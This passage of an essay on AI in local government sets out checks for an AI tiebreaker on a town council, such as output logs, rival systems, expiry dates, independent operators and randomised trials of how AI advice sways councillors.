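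The log has to keep the original output because a second run may not reproduce it. Everett and colleagues observed that their system could give different doctors different diagnoses for the same case. If a system used as a tiebreaker would vote yes on 30 percent of runs, a clerk who secretly ran it five times would have an 83 percent chance of getting at least one yes and could submit that answer. The operator should therefore run it once, in front of witnesses, or announce beforehand how many runs will count.

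Logs deter misconduct only if someone reads them, and they miss questions that council members ask a chatbot on their own phones. Publishing the logs immediately could also expose personal data or help bidders. Delaying publication can solve some of these problems, but residents may then learn about a mistake too late to stop a decision such as the sale of a clinic.

A rival AI system can point out mistakes in time to correct them. The council could ask two systems the same question and study any answers that differ. If each system is wrong on 10 percent of 200 yes-or-no questions a year, each makes 20 mistakes. The benefit depends on how many of those mistakes they share, because the comparison won't reveal a mistake that both systems make.

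| Mistakes the two systems share | Items on which they disagree | Items on which both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that coincide by chance | 36 | 2 |
| Half | 20 | 10 |
| All | 0 | 20 |

Two products built on the same model could be close to the bottom row. Using different suppliers and source documents should help, although two models may still have learned the same error from public text.

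People may also find several AIs harder to resist than one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examines this pressure to conform in an experiment where people made a prediction, read the predictions and explanations of one or more AIs in turn, and then decided again. A council using two systems could reduce the pressure by asking the second to find faults in the first one's analysis.

### Expiry dates and an independent operator

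An expiry date addresses the gradual growth of an AI system's role. For example, the tie-only seat might end after two years unless three of the four councillors voted to renew it. The AI system would have no vote on its own renewal, so a 2–2 split would close the seat.

Renewal can become routine, especially if staff no longer know how to work without the system. The council could guard against this by switching the system off for a month before the renewal vote. If nobody could estimate the cost of a new library roof without it, members would know how dependent the office had become. The expiry date also matters, because if the seat expired a week before the budget deadline, members might renew it for lack of time to arrange an alternative.

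An independent operator guards against officials or suppliers steering the system. A regional auditor, for instance, could hold the instructions, approve updates and suspend the system without the council's permission. The auditor would also need a secure budget, so that the council could not put pressure on it by threatening to cut its funding. In Albania, by contrast, the agency that runs Diella belongs to the government it serves.

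A small town probably can't afford its own operator, so many towns might share one. If 50 towns each had ten ties a year, a single biased instruction could affect 500 decisions a year. Using different operators would limit the damage, but each would need enough skilled staff to notice when a supplier had changed something. Voters also can't easily remove an independent operator, so elected officials would need a public procedure for dismissing one that did the job badly.

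### A trial on one council

These checks may reduce an AI adviser's influence without anyone knowing by how much. A member's vote that matches the advice is poor evidence of influence, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, because the member may already have held that view. Comparing members' votes before and after they read the advice is better, but the debate may also change their minds, and their first votes may reflect what they learned from earlier advice.

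A randomised trial gets around much of this. Suppose a council decides 200 items a year, approves half of them without AI, and wants to know whether advice raises approvals to 60 percent. It withholds the advice on a random half of its items. It wants 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. It also chooses the usual 5 percent level, meaning a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the advice has no effect. The number of items needed in each half is approximately:

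(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The two halves total 770 items, so the trial would take almost four years. It would end after the next election in many towns and long after a two-year expiry date.

A smaller effect would take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 50 to 55 percent requires about 1,562 items in each half, or more than 15 years. Small effects are a realistic possibility. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

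The approval rate may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied child protection teams of about five people in Colorado, who discussed each report until they agreed on whether to investigate. In a trial covering 4,681 children, the teams could see an algorithm's risk score for a random set of families. Access to the score changed which families the teams investigated, but not the overall rate of investigations. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries.

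A council could miss its adviser's influence in the same way. Suppose the system recommends approving half of all motions and rejecting the other half. Without advice, the council approves 50 percent of each group. With advice, it approves 60 percent of the motions the system recommends approving and 40 percent of those it recommends rejecting, so total approvals stay at 50 percent. To detect the change, the clerk would have the system record a sealed recommendation on every item, including those where members never see it. The council would then compare how often its decisions match the recommendation when members see it and when they don't. In this example, the match rate rises from 50 to 60 percent with advice, and detecting that rise again takes 385 items in each group.

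Grimon and Mills also kept families in the same group if someone reported them again. A council should likewise keep a motion in the same group if it returns. Otherwise, members might read the advice on the clinic in March and remember it when the motion comes back in June without advice.

### Pooling councils

Twenty similar councils would together decide 4,000 items a year and could reach 770 in about ten weeks. But members who receive advice on some items may treat all their items differently. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how people adapt to it.

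In their model, automation bias grows as people receive more advice. Suppose advice raises agreement with the system by 10 percentage points at first, and by 20 after people have received it on every item for a long time. If a trial gives people advice on only half of their items, their habit grows about half as strong, so the trial would show an effect of about 15 points. A government that relied on this result when introducing the advice on every item would underestimate its eventual influence.

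They propose assigning whole decision-makers to different schedules. A trial with councils over five periods would have ten groups. One would always have the advice, one would never have it, four would start getting it at different times, and four would begin with it and lose it at different times. The results at one point in the trial might look like this, using invented figures.

| Council's history | Sound decisions per 100 |
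|---|---|
| Has never had the advice | 60 |
| Is receiving it for the first time | 70 |
| Has always had it | 64 |
| Always had it until now | 55 |

The advice immediately adds ten sound decisions, but long use reduces that gain to four. Councils that lose the advice make five fewer sound decisions than those that never had it, which would suggest that members had lost skill. These comparisons directly test the sceptics' main predictions. The decline might have occurred because members began to follow all the advice or because they began to ignore it all. The comparisons don't show which, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews.

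The design needs many councils. Decisions within one council resemble each other, so 200 items from a single town provide less information than 200 from different towns. If the correlation between a council's decisions is only 0.05, then 8,000 items from 40 councils are worth about 730 independent items when researchers compare whole councils. That is slightly fewer than the simple trial needed, even before dividing the councils into ten groups. The system also has to stay the same, so a supplier could not replace the model during the trial.

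### What randomisation cannot reveal

A trial that withholds advice in some cases may not show what would happen if people always received it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who wants to treat cases consistently and pays attention to a risk score only if she sees it often enough. If she needs to see it in more than 60 percent of cases, a trial that shows it in half would find almost no influence, even though showing it in every case would change many decisions.

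*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of risk scores in bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. One judge saw the score only for even-numbered cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) later found that the recommendations had not made the judge's use of cash bail more accurate. The score may have been unhelpful, or the judge may have paid little attention to it because it appeared in only half the cases. Imai and colleagues looked for effects of one case on the next and found none, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect them.

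Councillors can also spoil a trial by asking a chatbot about the items that come without official advice. Both halves would then receive similar advice, and the difference between them would shrink. A trial also misses any influence AI has before the agenda is written. If staff used the same AI to draft all the motions, it would have affected every item, whether or not councillors saw its recommendation.

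A trial also can't show whether the advice changed a particular decision. Residents can't learn from an average effect of ten percentage points whether their clinic would have stayed open without the advice. The largest decisions are too rare to study separately, but rehearsals can help a little. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a simulation in which people reviewed 12 court cases each, with or without AI recommendations. Former councillors could do the same with old decisions on hospitals and ports, although their mistakes would have no real consequences.

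### Protecting a tie-only seat

The four-member council could combine several of these checks in one procedure.

1. The clerk removes excluded subjects, and any member can object to the clerk's choice.
2. The members debate and submit sealed votes without any official AI analysis.
3. If the votes split 2–2, the voting software asks an independent operator to run the system once, without revealing who voted which way.
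4. The operator publishes the AI's vote and reasons, and keeps the full record for an auditor.
5. The seat expires after two years unless three councillors vote to renew it.

This would keep the AI system's official role very close to what the rule allows. It could vote only if there was a tie, and its official analysis could not influence the members on that motion. But the town would give up useful advice on the other motions.

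The procedure can't stop members from consulting AI privately. If all four consult the same model that breaks the ties, its advice could influence every vote, while the official record would show it deciding only a few. The council could require members to disclose such use, but would have trouble checking. The procedure also can't stop a member from abstaining to create a tie, or prevent two hostile factions from sending most of their business to the system. A cap of ten AI votes a year, after which tied motions would fail, would limit how much the factions could send, though they might then fight over which motions came first.

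Measuring the tiebreaker's accuracy would remain slow, and residents still couldn't vote the system out over a bad choice on the clinic.

The councillors could also repeal the whole procedure at an ordinary meeting. Putting it in a town charter that only residents can amend would prevent this, but would also make a badly written rule harder to fix.
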